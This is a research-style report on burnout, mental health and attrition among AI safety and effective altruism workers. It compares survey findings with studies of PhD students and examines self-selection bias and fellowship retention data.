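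### Whether involvement helps or harms

In the 2022 edition of the annual survey of effective altruists, respondents judged whether their experiences with EA ideas and the EA community had improved or worsened their mental health. Sleegers and Moss (2023) report in *EA Survey 2022* that 36.8% said EA had improved it, 36.0% said it had stayed about the same, and 16.4% said it had got worse, including 2.8% who said much worse. The rest, about one in nine, were presumably unsure or didn't answer.

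Sleegers and Moss do not report how many people answered this question, but the narrow margins of error on their other results suggest that a few thousand took the survey. Because they recruited people for a general survey, this is the best available sample of effective altruists. It is not a sample of AI safety workers, though, since it includes students, donors and people who attend a local group once a month, and many of them have no EA job that could cause burnout.

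Respondents who were more engaged with EA were more likely to say that it had improved their mental health, and also more likely to say that it had harmed it. Less engaged people mostly reported no change, which makes sense if they spend only a few evenings a year on it. AI safety workers who belong to the community would usually be among the more engaged, for whom both effects are more common.

Three staff members of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports the community, reviewed the evidence in *Positive effects of EA on mental health* (Wise, Low and Darnell, 2025). They concluded that EA seems to be neutral or good for most people who engage with it. For their article, David Moss reanalysed the 2022 survey answers and found no significant differences by gender, race, engagement or preferred causes. This is consistent with the finding about engagement, because the average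 can stay the same if involvement helps some people more and harms others more.

Moss found no difference in mental health between people who focus on present-day problems, such as global poverty, and those who focus on the long-term future, a group that includes most effective altruists worried about AI. This is mildly reassuring for AI safety, because if thinking about extinction were making many people ill, the second group should have had worse mental health. But these were quick analyses, and many people in the second group think about extinction much less often than someone who works on it full-time.

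The Centre has an interest in finding that EA is good for people, and Rethink Wellbeing has an interest in finding unmet need. Wise and colleagues acknowledge that people who left EA after bad experiences are probably under-represented, and that concern about existential risk may have grown since 2022. As far as they know, nobody has compared effective altruists with similar people outside the movement. A conscientious person who worries about AI might otherwise have worried about something else, such as climate change.

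### Why the results seem to disagree

Reading only one of these surveys could be misleading. The 2019 survey might suggest that nearly half of effective altruists are mentally ill, and the 2022 survey might suggest that joining the community improves mental health.

| Survey | Who took part | Answers | One main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First EA mental health survey, 2019 | Effective altruists who volunteered | 303 | 45% had ever had a diagnosis |
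| Second EA mental health survey, 2021 | Effective altruists who were struggling | 352 | 49% wanted support with burnout |
| Sleegers and Moss, 2022 data | Effective altruists in general | Probably a few thousand | 16% said EA had worsened their mental health |
| Jennings and colleagues, 2023 | Mainly people interested in mental health | About 187 | 58% rated their mental health good or better |
| Greenberg's survey for 80,000 Hours, 2026 | People working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes | 60 to 110 | 59% had some experience of burnout |

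Much of the disagreement between the surveys comes from differences in whom they invited. The 2021 organizers sought out people with mental-health difficulties, and those were the people who responded. Greenberg's team sought people who work in the field, so its sample included few of the students and occasional attendees who make up part of the 2022 sample.

The surveys also measured different things. Most covered symptoms or diagnoses, while the 2022 question was about the effect of involvement. For example, someone who has been anxious since school might move to a new city for an AI safety job and make friends there. In Greenberg's survey they would still report anxiety and difficulty switching off from work, but in the 2022 survey they might truthfully say that EA had improved their mental health. A 59% rate of burnout is therefore compatible with only 16% of people thinking that EA had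 harmed them.

When people say how involvement has affected their mental health, they are partly guessing, because they have to compare their lives with lives they didn't lead. People who have built a career and a circle of friends around a movement may also be reluctant to conclude that it made them unhappy. Questions about symptoms avoid these problems, but they can't show whether the work caused the symptoms. Since doctoral students report many of the same problems, a high rate of symptoms doesn't by itself show that AI safety is unusually hard on people.

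A weakness of all these surveys is that people who have left the community are unlikely to answer them. They unsubscribe from newsletters and stop reading the forums where organizers post links. Those who left because of burnout have even less reason to describe it to their former community.

### How self-selection can inflate a rate

A mental health survey can overstate burnout if burned-out people are more likely to respond because the subject matters more to them. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 people in a field are burned out, and all 1,000 see a link to the survey. If 15% of the burned-out people respond and 5% of the others do, the survey will get 45 responses from burned-out people and 35 from everyone else. The reported burnout rate will be 56%, almost double the true rate of 30%, even if everyone answers honestly.

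A bigger survey would not correct the error. If the field had 10,000 people and they responded at the same rates, the organizer would get 800 answers and the same wrong figure of 56%. The margin of error would be much smaller, which would make the figure look more trustworthy.

Self-selection can also make burnout look rarer than it is, because exhausted people may be the least willing to fill in a long questionnaire. Suppose 300 people in a community of 1,000 are burned out. If 5% of them respond and 10% of the others do, the organizer gets 15 answers from the first group and 70 from the second, and reports a burnout rate of 18% instead of 30%. When Rethink Wellbeing announced its 15-minute survey in 2026, one reader suggested a five-minute version to get more responses. A shorter survey might also have reached more of the people who were too tired for the long one.

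The same arithmetic can be run backwards from Greenberg's 59% to estimate the true rate among the people who could have answered. The result depends on how much more or less likely people with some experience of burnout were to take part than others.

| Likelihood of answering, compared with people who had no experience of burnout | True rate that would produce 59% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 74% |
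| Equally likely | 59% |
| Twice as likely | 42% |
| Three times as likely | 32% |

Nobody knows which row is right, but the lower rows seem more plausible than the top one, because people are more likely to answer a survey about psychological difficulties if the subject concerns them. A reasonable guess is that fewer than 59% of the people in these jobs have had some experience of burnout, and that even fewer are burned out at any one time.

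People who have left the field are a separate source of error, because the survey doesn't reach them. Suppose that in the year before the imaginary survey another 100 people burned out and left. Of the 1,100 people who had worked in the field during the year, 400 had burned out, or 36%. Even if all the remaining 1,000 answered, the organizer would still get 30%. That error is small for most purposes, but a study of attrition needs data on the 100 people the survey missed.

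### The estimate that 6 to 7% of output is lost

After the podcast, a writer on the EA Forum asked Fable 5, an AI model from Anthropic, to estimate how much productivity the AI safety field loses to mental health problems. The estimate was 6 to 7% of total output, with an 80% confidence interval of about 3 to 13%. The writer had only skimmed the model's report but found the conclusion fairly reasonable, and guessed that the real loss was larger. A 6.5% loss would be equivalent to losing about 70 full-time people from a workforce of 1,100, or 195 from a workforce of 3,000.

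Nobody has measured the main input to the model's estimate, so a human analyst would have had the same difficulty. In Greenberg's survey, 52% of respondents said that psychological problems at least moderately hurt their effectiveness. If only those people lost any output, they would have to lose an average of 12.5% each to produce the model's figure of a 6.5% total loss, though the model may have reached that figure differently. On the same assumption, its range of 3 to 13% corresponds to an average loss of 6 to 25% per affected person. A respondent could mean any loss in that range by "moderately".

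The 52% figure is also uncertain, because people with mental-health problems may have been more likely to answer. If so, the true share might be 30%, and an average loss of 12.5% per affected person would reduce the field's output by about 4%.

Other figures from these communities don't narrow the range much. Over two weeks, respondents to the 2019 survey worked 16,737 hours and missed 1,758 because of mental health problems. If they would otherwise have worked the missed hours, they lost 9.5% of their working time, not counting time when they worked more slowly than usual. People with a diagnosis missed about 11 hours on average, and the others about two. A few people who had lost a job because of their illness, and so missed about 40 hours a week, may have raised the average considerably.

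In the 2023 survey, respondents worked nearly 15 hours less than they had planned for the week. Mental health can't be blamed for the whole shortfall, because weekly plans are often too optimistic. Rethink Wellbeing has advertised its therapy program with a much higher figure, stating that 74% of effective altruists affected by poor mental health have unmet needs and that this could reduce productivity by up to 35%. If everyone in Greenberg's 52% lost that much, the total loss would be 18%, but "up to" describes the worst cases, so the average would be lower. The same advertisement reports that participants gained the equivalent of about eight working hours a week. Those are participants' own estimates, and people who have just put weeks of effort into a course may overestimate its benefits.

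Given these figures, a loss of a few percent to perhaps a little over 10% is plausible, and the model's central estimate is as good a guess as any. That estimate is not a survey result, and it is too uncertain to support precise financial decisions. The forum writer guessed that reducing the loss by one percentage point would be worth at least millions of dollars to the field, but admitted that the math was fake.

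The estimate is also higher than the amount that better mental health support could recover, because every workforce loses some output to anxiety and depression, and treatment doesn't work for everyone. One commenter on the forum post argued that people in AI safety feel anxious partly because they believe the stakes are very high and too few people are working on the problem, and that the same belief leads them to change careers and work hard. Someone who stopped believing this might feel less anxious but also get less done.

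## How PhD students and early-career scientists compare

In Greenberg's survey of people working on AI safety and similar causes, 59% had some experience of burnout. Doctoral students and postdocs (researchers on temporary contracts after a PhD) are the obvious comparison for judging whether that is unusual among ambitious young researchers. Most are in their twenties or thirties, they compete for a small number of permanent jobs, and their projects often fail. Well over a hundred studies cover their mental health, though many relied on volunteers, as the EA surveys did.

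### Surveys of doctoral students

One of the more careful surveys, conducted in 2013, invited all 12,191 junior researchers at universities in Flanders, Belgium. A third took part, including 3,659 PhD students. In *Work organization and mental health problems in PhD students*, Levecque, Anseel and colleagues (2017) found that 32% of these students reported at least four of the 12 symptoms on a standard questionnaire, such as feeling under constant strain. They treated four symptoms as a sign that someone had a common psychiatric disorder, especially depression, or was at risk of one.

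People in Belgium's national health surveys had answered the same 12 questions, which provides a benchmark. The PhD students' rate was 2.4 times that of highly educated adults in general, 2.8 times that of highly educated employees and 1.9 times that of students in higher education. That implies rates of roughly 13%, 11% and 17% in those groups. But two thirds of the junior researchers didn't respond, and unhappy ones may have been more willing to answer questions about their working lives. Respondents were fairly similar to the whole population of junior researchers in age, sex and subject, but may still have differed in mental health.

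Evans and colleagues (2018) claimed that graduate students were more than six times as likely as the general public to have depression or anxiety. Their 2,279 respondents, mostly PhD students, answered an online questionnaire circulated by email and social media. About 41% scored as moderately or severely anxious and 39% as moderately or severely depressed, against 6% of the public for each. *A lack of evidence for six times more anxiety and depression* (Duffy, Thanhouser and Derry, 2019) disputed the claim in the same journal. Surveys of young adults with comparable cut-offs usually find depressive symptoms in 8–17%, and against that benchmark Evans and colleagues' respondents would be two to five times as likely to be depressed. The respondents were also volunteers, so even that range is probably too high.

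*Systematic review and meta-analysis of depression, anxiety, and suicidal ideation* (Satinsky, Kimura and colleagues, 2021) pooled the studies available by 2019. It found clinically significant symptoms of depression in 24% of PhD students (16 studies, 23,469 students) and clinically significant anxiety in 17% (nine studies, 15,626 students). Depression rates in individual studies ranged from 10% to 47%, partly because the studies used different questionnaires. A University of California survey found depression in 38% of PhD students, while a larger American dataset that used a different questionnaire, the PHQ-9, showed a rate of 17%. Across only the studies that used the PHQ-9, the pooled rate was 18%.

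*Prevalence and severity of mental health problems in early-career researchers* (Dreisoerner, Goetz and colleagues, 2026), the newest and largest review, gives higher figures. It combined data on 138,446 people and found that about 30% scored above the threshold for depression and about 30% above the threshold for anxiety, though average symptoms were mild. Fewer than 3% of the participants were postdocs, so in practice this is another estimate for PhD students. In the studies that measured burnout, the most severe component was a sense of achieving little, and the least severe was detachment. That sense of achieving little seems similar to the imposter syndrome that 60% of Greenberg's respondents reported.

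Dreisoerner and colleagues also show how much recruitment matters. Studies of volunteers found elevated distress in 33% of people. The review lists the rate as 2.6% lower in studies that invited everyone or a random sample, but this appears to be a difference on the transformed scale used in the calculations. Converting it back gives about 19% for the better-sampled studies. (The same conversion exactly reproduces the review's separate figures for before and during the pandemic.) On a severity scale from 0 to 100, volunteers averaged 36 and participants in the better-sampled studies about 19. The two sets of studies also differed in other ways, including which disorders they covered, so recruitment may not explain the whole gap.

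### Nature's surveys

The journal Nature regularly surveys PhD students and postdocs around the world, and anyone who sees the link can take part. More than 6,000 PhD students responded in 2019, and 36% of them had sought help for anxiety or depression caused by their studies, Chemistry World reported. More than three quarters spent at least 41 hours a week on their PhD, and about a quarter spent 51 to 60. About a fifth had experienced bullying, most often by a supervisor, according to Times Higher Education's *One in three PhD students seeks mental health help, says survey* (2019).

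Of the roughly 7,600 respondents to Nature's first postdoc survey, in 2020, 51% had considered leaving active research because of work-related mental health concerns. That year may not be typical, since six in ten thought the pandemic had damaged their career prospects. In the second postdoc survey, which had 3,838 usable responses, postdocs were slightly more optimistic about their careers. *Nature's 2023 postdoc survey* (2023) links this to better options outside academia.

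The latest survey of PhD students, in June and July 2025, had 3,785 respondents in 107 countries. Nature's *How money, politics and technology are redefining the PhD experience in 2025* reports that satisfaction had recovered from its pandemic low, though harassment and inadequate supervision were still widespread. Mental health may not have recovered as much. In Dreisoerner and colleagues' review, 24% of early-career researchers had elevated distress before 2020, 34% during the pandemic and 33% from 2023 onwards.

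### What Swedish medical records show

*The Impact of PhD Studies on Mental Health* (Bergvall, Fernström and colleagues, 2024) linked Sweden's register of all collected prescriptions to education records for 20,085 people who began a PhD between 2006 and 2017. Nobody had to volunteer, so unhappy students were no more likely to be included than others, and students who dropped out stayed in the data. The register also covered the years before the PhD, so the study could compare students with their earlier selves. The control group was people of the same age and sex who had earned a master's degree in the same field and year but never started a PhD.

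Before starting their programs, PhD students used antidepressants, anti-anxiety drugs and sleeping pills about as often as the control group. Their use then climbed each year, and by the fifth year it was about 40% higher than in the year before they began. It dropped after that, when many had finished. The timing makes it unlikely that PhD programs simply attract people who are already ill.

The 40% rise amounts to 2.5 percentage points, or one extra person in 40. For comparison, Bergvall and colleagues found that among people who had unexpectedly lost a parent, use of the same drugs rose by 3 points in the year of the death and was back to normal by the second year after it.

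Students might also have become more willing to see a doctor. Bergvall and colleagues checked this by looking at hospital admissions for mental disorders, which depend less on willingness to seek help. Admissions also rose, by a larger proportion but from a very low level. Medication use increased in every area except medical and health sciences.

A second Swedish study, *PhD studies hurt mental health, but less than previously feared* (Keloharju, Knüpfer and colleagues, 2024), used stricter criteria and a smaller group: 3,407 Swedish-born students who started between 2009 and 2011. It found that 6.7% were diagnosed with depression or treated for it in a given year, compared with 5.6% of master's graduates who had not gone on to a PhD. Essentially all of the difference arose during the program. On these figures, PhD students are about a fifth more likely than their peers to be depressed,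 whereas in the Flemish survey they were more than twice as likely as other highly educated people to be at risk.

The registers miss people who never get treatment. In the studies Satinsky and colleagues reviewed, only about a quarter of PhD students with mental health problems were receiving treatment. A quarter of the 24% with depression would be 6%, close to the Swedish rate, so the survey and register figures may be more consistent than they seem. However, screening questionnaires identify about twice as many people as clinical interviews do. Keloharju and colleagues adjusted their figure for comparison with the surveys and got 10.4%, still less than half of Satinsky and colleagues' estimate.

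Sweden is also a comparatively good place to do a PhD, because most students are university employees with parental leave and a right to change supervisors, so American students might fare worse. But a study in New Zealand also found that doing a PhD affected mental well-being less than earlier research had suggested, according to Times Higher Education's *PhD study has minimal impact on mental well-being, study claims*.

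Doctoral study does seem to harm some people's mental health, but the effect looks much smaller in records that cover everyone than in surveys of volunteers. Nobody has comparable records for AI safety workers, but such records would probably show a smaller problem there than there now appears to be.

### Dropping out and leaving science

Between 30% and 50% of doctoral students leave without a degree, depending on the country and subject, according to studies that Satinsky and colleagues cite. In the United States, the Council of Graduate Schools followed students who started in the 1990s and found that about 57% finished within ten years.

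| Field | Finished a PhD within ten years |
|---|---|
| Engineering | 64% |
| Life sciences | 63% |
| Social sciences | 56% |
| Mathematics and physical sciences | 55% |
| Humanities | 49% |

Many people who finish a PhD don't stay in academic science. Kwiek and Szymula (2024) followed scientists in 38 mostly wealthy countries who published their first paper in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten. Some of them were still doing research, since a chemist who joins a drug company may never publish again. Counting AI safety researchers by their papers would also miss some who are still working, because frontier labs keep some of their work private.

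Most of the information about why people leave comes from people who are thinking of leaving. *Nearly half of PhD students have an increased risk of mental health*, from the Dutch association of PhD candidates (PNN), reports that 41.6% had considered quitting. Doubts about science were a reason for 24%, and mental health problems for 12.8%. Other reasons were doubts about their own ability and trouble with a supervisor. "Doubts about science" is vague and could cover both a failing project and a dislike of academic life. Still, people gave it as a reason about twice as often as mental health, even though a third of the candidates had serious symptoms of burnout.

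The Swedish records include actual departures. Students who used psychiatric medication were 50% more likely to drop out than the average student. Bergvall and colleagues describe this as a correlation, and causation could run either way, since a failing PhD can make someone ill. In 2016, 13.5% of active PhD students took such medication. If they dropped out at one and a half times the average rate, they would account for about a fifth of all dropouts. Some of the others were no doubt ill and untreated, but many probably left because of money, a better job or a project that had gone nowhere.

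### The argument on the EA Forum

In 2026, commenters on the EA Forum post that had estimated AI safety's lost productivity argued about whether distress in the field needs a special explanation. One commenter, who did not work in the field, had asked a chatbot to find figures for academia, and they looked similar to Greenberg's. The commenter concluded that much of the distress probably came from long hours, poor boundaries, competition for status and uncertain careers. On this view, people in AI safety may prefer to blame the seriousness of the subject because that explanation is more flattering.

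| Problem | Greenberg's survey | Academic figure | What the academic figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off from work | 68% | 78% | PhD students who ranked work–life balance among their top five concerns |
| Imposter syndrome | 60% | 42% | Frequent imposter thoughts among 302 Australian PhD students |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% | 17% | PhD students above a clinical threshold for anxiety |
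| Loneliness or isolation | 32% | 24% | Severe loneliness among 222 doctoral researchers in Berlin during the pandemic |
| Depression or hopelessness | 29% | 24% | PhD students above a clinical threshold for depression |
| Considered cutting back or leaving | 45% | 51% | Postdocs who had considered leaving research over work-related mental health, in 2020 |

The 17% and the second 24% match Satinsky and colleagues' review, and the 51% matches Nature's postdoc survey. However, the chatbot gave nine studies as the source of the review's depression estimate, which actually came from 16. The anxiety estimate came from nine. The chatbot also attributed rates of anxiety and depressive symptoms of 39.3% and 26.5% to Nature's postdoc survey. Those look more like results from a clinical scale than from a careers survey, so the table omits them.

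None of the six pairs measures quite the same thing. The last pair is the closest match, because both questions asked whether people had thought about leaving for psychological reasons. But Greenberg's question also included cutting back, which should raise the figure, and Nature asked postdocs during a pandemic. The anxiety pair is the worst match. Greenberg's respondents chose "anxiety or worry" from a list of problems, and many people who worry would score below a clinical threshold, so the gap between 54% and 17% doesn't show that people in AI safety are three times as anxious as PhD students.

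The comparison also left out the Greenberg team's finding that very few respondents appeared to have generalized anxiety disorder or major depression, which might have been the most comparable result. In Satinsky and colleagues' review, about one in four PhD students had clinically significant symptoms of depression. The same rate among Greenberg's respondents would be at least 14 people, even for the question with the fewest answers. "Very few" suggests a lower rate, although the two studies may have used different thresholds. On this evidence, people in AI safety and similar causes could be better off than doctoral students.

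A second commenter accepted that the rates were similar but drew the opposite conclusion. Early-career academics have low pay, too many competitors and no job security, while AI safety is comparatively well funded. If people in AI safety are just as distressed without those pressures, the commenter argued, something else must be affecting them, most obviously the prospect of catastrophe. The commenter added that universities have known about their problem for decades without solving it, so AI safety organizations should not expect to find a solution there to copy.

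This argument depends on the rates being similar, which the table can't establish. It also assumes that money protects researchers from distress. The Flemish students cast doubt on that assumption, because a third of them were at risk even though many had full-time contracts and were better off financially than most of their peers in private-sector jobs.

A third comment challenged the idea that AI safety lacks academia's pressures. It cited a projection of 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowship places in 2026, plus about 300 places in other fellowships. One estimate put the staff of self-described AI safety organizations at about 1,100. These numbers are not directly comparable, as the comment noted, because the fellowship places are a yearly total and many are short or part-time. If 2,250 fellowships each lasted three months, about 560 people would hold one at any given time, which is still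 a large group compared with a permanent staff of 1,100, or even 3,000. Many fellows then have to apply for an extension, a grant or another fellowship. Postdocs also move from contract to contract, but their contracts usually last years, so fellows may have to apply again for funding or a place sooner and more often.

The third comment is persuasive about fellows and researchers on grants, but it applies much less to people with permanent contracts at frontier labs. Nobody has published how many people are in each position.

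### How well the ordinary explanation fits

If familiar working conditions explain most of the distress in AI safety, they should also predict distress among PhD students, and in Flanders some of them did. The strongest predictor was work interfering with family life, followed by heavy workloads. Students also did worse when they had little control over their work or were shut out of their team's decisions. An inspiring supervisor helped a little. In a separate survey of more than 2,600 early-career researchers, 76% said their supervisor had a moderate to severe effect on their mental health, according to Chemistry World's *Supervisors can make or break wellbeing of early-career researchers, survey finds*.

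The evidence on insecure posts is more mixed. Flemish students on project money or personal scholarships had 35–40% higher odds of being at risk than assistant lecturers, but the type of contract mattered much less than workload. In Sweden, students on scholarships were no more likely to start psychiatric medication than those with formal jobs. Students employed by a company were 28% less likely to start it than those employed by a university. Bergvall and colleagues suggest that university students may worry more about their prospects, though companies may also hire different kinds of people. In a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 Dutch academics, about a quarter had symptoms of depression or anxiety, which the organizers linked to temporary contracts and pressure to publish (Voxweb, *A quarter of academics experience symptoms of depression or anxiety*, 2026).

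These studies support the first commenter's claim about long hours better than the one about short contracts, and none of them directly measured competition for status. All the factors that Levecque and colleagues included, from workload to whether students had children, together accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in who was at risk. The rest could be due to many other things, such as family history, illness or, in AI safety, fear of what the technology will do.

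In the 2022 survey of effective altruists, people who focused on the long-term future had no worse mental health than those who focused on present-day problems, which is some evidence that AI safety work carries no special burden. The usual pressures of research training seem a better starting explanation, mainly because researchers have shown that doctoral study can harm people who don't work on catastrophic risks. Fear of AI may still add to those pressures, especially for people who read about the danger all day and live with others who do the same.

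### What a fair comparison would need

A comparison first requires both groups to answer the same questions. In Dreisoerner and colleagues' review, the choice of scale accounted for about a third of the variation in rates between results. A survey of AI safety workers could use the PHQ-9 for depression and the GAD-7 for anxiety, because tens of thousands of early-career researchers have already completed them. Researchers would also need to give a burnout scale to both AI safety workers and a group of academics at the same time.

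Organizers should also recruit both groups in the same way. They could invite everyone on staff lists, fellowship rosters and lists of grant recipients, including people who left in the past two years, and report how many replied. Recruiting through a link on the EA Forum would bring back the problem of self-selection. Comparing volunteers from AI safety with volunteers from academia would be a little better than comparing them with a random sample, but only if the same sort of people volunteered in both fields.

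AI safety workers should be compared with PhD students or early-career scientists of similar age, sex and type of contract. In Sweden, women were 1.67 times as likely as men to start psychiatric medication during a PhD, and students who began their PhD at 31 or older were at least 1.5 times as likely to do so as those who began before 26. A 26-year-old on a three-month AI safety fellowship could be compared with a first-year PhD student or a junior researcher on a short grant. A 38-year-old safety researcher with a permanent job at a frontier lab has more in common with an engineer on another team at the same company. If the safety researcher were more distressed than that engineer, working on AI safety would be a more plausible cause, because their pay, hours and employer would be much the same.

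The small size of the AI safety field makes groups within it hard to compare. A study would need about 360 people in each group to reliably distinguish a rate of 30% from one of 40%. One group that size would be a third of the AI safety workforce on the lowest recent estimate, and several times the number of people who answered Greenberg's survey.

Even a well-matched survey would show only that the groups differ, not why, because anxious people may be more likely to choose AI safety. The Swedish researchers addressed this problem by comparing the same people before and after they started. Fellowship programs could similarly give all applicants a short questionnaire when they apply and again a year later, whether or not they were accepted. Comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected would help separate the effect of the work from the traits of people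 who seek it, though rejection is also depressing, and some rejected applicants would enter the field another way.

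## How many people leave, and how that is estimated

Nobody has measured what share of AI safety workers leave the field each year. The closest figures are a loss of about 5% a year among staff of effective altruist organizations in 2020–21, and a report from MATS, a large AI safety fellowship, that about 80% of its alumni work in the field. These figures can't be compared directly, because the first is an annual rate for people who already had jobs and the second is the share of former trainees working in the field at a single moment.

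### Cohorts, snapshots and annual rates

A cohort study starts with a list of people who were in the field on one date and later checks how many are still there. If 80 out of 100 remain after five years, five-year retention is 80% and attrition is 20%.

If 20% of a group leaves over five years at a constant annual rate, that rate is about 4.4%, because the fifth root of 0.80 is 0.956. Dividing 20% by five gives 4%, which is slightly too low because each year's losses come out of a smaller group.

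The annual loss usually falls over time, because people who are going to leave tend to do so early. Suppose 100 people start and 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 of them leave in successive years. The five-year loss is again 20%, but a one-year study would find a loss of 10%. Someone who assumed that this rate would continue would predict a five-year loss of 41%. A study of the same group in its fifth year would find that only one of the remaining 81 people left.

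A snapshot counts how many of a program's alumni are in the field today, regardless of when they finished. It is easier to produce than a cohort study, but it overstates long-term retention when a program is growing. For example, if a fellowship doubles in size every year, from 20 fellows to 160, and 10% of its remaining alumni leave the field annually, only about 66% of the first cohort are still in the field four years after finishing. A snapshot taken then would show 84% for all alumni, mostly because more than half of them finished a year ago.

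### Estimates for effective altruists

The older estimates cover people in effective altruism (EA) generally, many of whom never worked on AI. In *Empirical data on value drift*, Savoie (2018) looked back at 38 people Savoie had met about five years earlier, during a first year in the movement. "Value drift" is the community's term for losing motivation to do altruistic things. Sixteen people had treated EA as a top priority, roughly equivalent to giving away half their income, and nine still did. Of the 22 whose commitment was closer to giving 10%, eight had kept it up. Altogether, 45% had the same level of commitment after five years.

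Most of the seven people who dropped out of the more committed group appear to have moved down to the 10% level, so perhaps only two of the 16 left completely. Savoie ignored changes of cause, so a donor who switched from an AI safety institute to malaria nets counted as staying, although a researcher who made the same switch would have left AI safety work. The sample consisted of people Savoie had kept in touch with, which probably made the losses look smaller than they were.

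A reader replied with a list of the 17 people on the Centre for Effective Altruism's team in 2011, and concluded that about 75% were still highly dedicated six and a half years later. The reader listed the current activities of four people as "unknown", and the estimate seems to count all four as dropouts. One of them later went back to work for the Centre. Someone the reader had counted as dedicated later stopped identifying much with EA. In a group of 17, reclassifying one person changes the result by about six percentage points.

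Peter Wildeford estimated retention using the annual survey of effective altruists. About 1,500 people took it in 2014, and 885 of those who took it in 2018 said they had joined the movement in 2014 or earlier. If both surveys reached a similar share of the movement, about 60% of the earlier group was still involved four years later. This method can't distinguish people who left the movement from people who stopped taking the survey. It also counts people who joined by 2014 but first took the survey in 2018, and they can offset real departures. When Wildeford tried to match respondents by email address, only about 27% reappeared the following year, but many of the others had probably used a different address.

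In 2020 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours reviewed six sets of data, including Savoie's and the survey. Another was an attendance list from a 2014 retreat. After six years, about ten of the 69 people on it (14%) had dropped out. Only one of the 24 speakers had, compared with about 20% of the other attendees. Todd counted people as still involved if they were doing anything at least as demanding as keeping the Giving What We Can pledge, a promise to donate 10% of one's income, so an AI safety researcher who left for a job at a bank and donated a tenth of the salary would have counted as still involved.

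Todd then estimated how many people in four groups would become less involved over five years, including those who would leave altogether.

| Group | Loss over five years | Equivalent constant annual loss |
|---|---|---|
| Highly engaged, enthusiastic and socially integrated (about 500 people) | 10% | 2.1% |
| The 2,000 most engaged people | 20% | 4.4% |
| Engaged, but not necessarily socially integrated | 30% | 6.9% |
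| Giving What We Can members not otherwise involved | 40% | 9.7% |

These estimates are Todd's own judgments, and he described them as not especially robust. They also assume that the EA community continues in roughly its current form. Todd said that EA had not yet been through a major public scandal, so its record might understate future losses. Two years later, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by one of the movement's largest donors, collapsed. The estimates are therefore best read as a guide to losses in years without a major scandal.

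A count from the following year supports the 20% figure. West (2021), in *Some 2021 CEA Retention Statistics*, followed up 129 people who had said they worked for an EA organization when they applied to an online conference in 2020. A computer search for their names and email addresses found that 70% had attended an event, read the EA Forum or otherwise used the Centre's services in 2021. West then looked up the remaining 39 by hand. Sixteen still had the same job, five had found another EA job, and West personally knew that eight were involved. Three had only ever been volunteers, one was untraceable, and six seemed to have left.

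Six out of 129 is 4.7%, so the automatic search had made the loss look about six times as large as it was, because most of the people missing from the records were still in the movement. But 4.7% probably slightly understates how many people left their jobs, since someone who had quit and still read the forum would have counted as retained. With so few departures, the data are consistent with an annual loss of about 2% to 10%, which at a constant rate would mean losing between 10% and 40% over five years.

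### Comparison with other movements

A 20% loss over five years is hard to judge without a comparison. For *Retention in EA* (2021), West spent a day looking for comparisons and found three.

| Group | Loss over five years | What counted as a loss |
|---|---|---|
| The 2,000 most engaged effective altruists | 20% | Becoming less involved |
| Committed members of Southern Baptist youth groups | 54% | No longer being highly involved in church |
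| Vegetarians | 53–77% | Giving up the diet |
| People who signed up for Freedom Summer, a 1964 civil rights campaign | About 15–51% | Anything from leaving activism altogether to not being very involved in the antinuclear movement |

A reader noticed that the 14–26% listed for vegetarians in West's table is a range of annual rates, entered by mistake. The corrected range is based on an estimate that the average vegetarian keeps to the diet for 3.9 to 7.2 years. With the correction, EA appears to retain its most engaged members better than the churches or vegetarianism do.

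However, the comparison depends heavily on how leaving is defined. The church figure comes from *An assessment of dropout rates of former youth ministry participants*, which surveyed young adults from twelve Southern Baptist churches about their current involvement. Of the most committed former youth group members, 42% were no longer highly involved. West converted this to 54% over five years, because many of them had left school only a year or two before. But only 8% had dropped below moderate involvement. One commenter thought the 8% was the fairer comparison, which would make the churches look better than EA.

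The study also had the same problem as the EA surveys, since it recruited respondents through church mailing lists and Facebook groups. A later study of 502 people from 17 churches found that 95.4% had stayed, but it probably had this problem too.

The Freedom Summer figures come from a follow-up about 20 years after the campaign. By then 48% of the volunteers were active in some social movement, but only 11% were very involved in the antinuclear movement. Either figure could be called the share who stayed. All three comparisons suggest that EA has no obvious retention problem, but they show little more than that. None of them involved paid careers, so they are even weaker evidence about AI safety jobs.

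### What fellowship alumni report

Most of the data on AI safety itself comes from MATS, which runs three-month fellowships and extends many of them. In its announcement for summer 2026, MATS says that it has trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of alumni now work directly in AI safety or security. In the previous round's announcement, it applied the 80% only to alumni who had graduated before 2025. That restriction makes the figure more informative, because recent graduates have had little time to leave. MATS doesn't explain in either announcement how it traced alumni or how it treated those it couldn't find.

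An earlier survey, conducted in early and mid-2024, covered alumni of the first four MATS programs, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023. It got 72 responses, a 46% response rate. Of the respondents, 49% were employed or interning in AI alignment or control and another 29% were doing alignment research independently, for a total of 78%, or 56 people. Only one respondent (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities.

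The 78% describes people at one point in time, between several months and about two years after they finished. It isn't a retention rate, because some of the other 22% may never have had a job or grant in the field. Some of the 21 independent researchers may have been living on savings, in which case they were not doing paid or funded AI safety work. One respondent, who had been applying for safety jobs for years and had found short grants too stressful, could easily have been in a different category six months later.

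MATS also followed up with fellows from a four-month extension that ended in July 2024. About five months later, it got information on 18 of the 36. Of those 18, eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety work, and three (17%) were unemployed. MATS described the unemployment as a partial failure to prepare fellows for life after the program, but noted that interested researchers outnumbered safety jobs.

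These fellows should have had better prospects than most, because the extension required a mentor's endorsement, independent funding and a good research plan. Even so, six of the 18 were doing independent research, which usually means applying for more money, and three were unemployed. Under a rule that allowed a six-month gap, those three would not yet count as departures. A second check in mid-2025 could have shown whether they had returned to the field and whether any of the six had run out of funding.

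A 2025 survey by MATS has much more positive results but is less useful. MATS received 123 responses, from perhaps a quarter of everyone it had trained, and analyzed 106 of them by cohort. It reported that 83–100% of each cohort's respondents were at an AI safety organization and 50–100% were at a frontier lab. Few people have two employers, so the categories must overlap or the coding must be wrong. The written summary instead puts 50–80% or more at AI safety nonprofits and companies. Nearly a third of the 106 respondents came from the summer 2025 program and its extension, so they had only just finished or were still taking part. MATS warns that the respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni and treats the results as an upper bound.

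### How much the missing answers could matter

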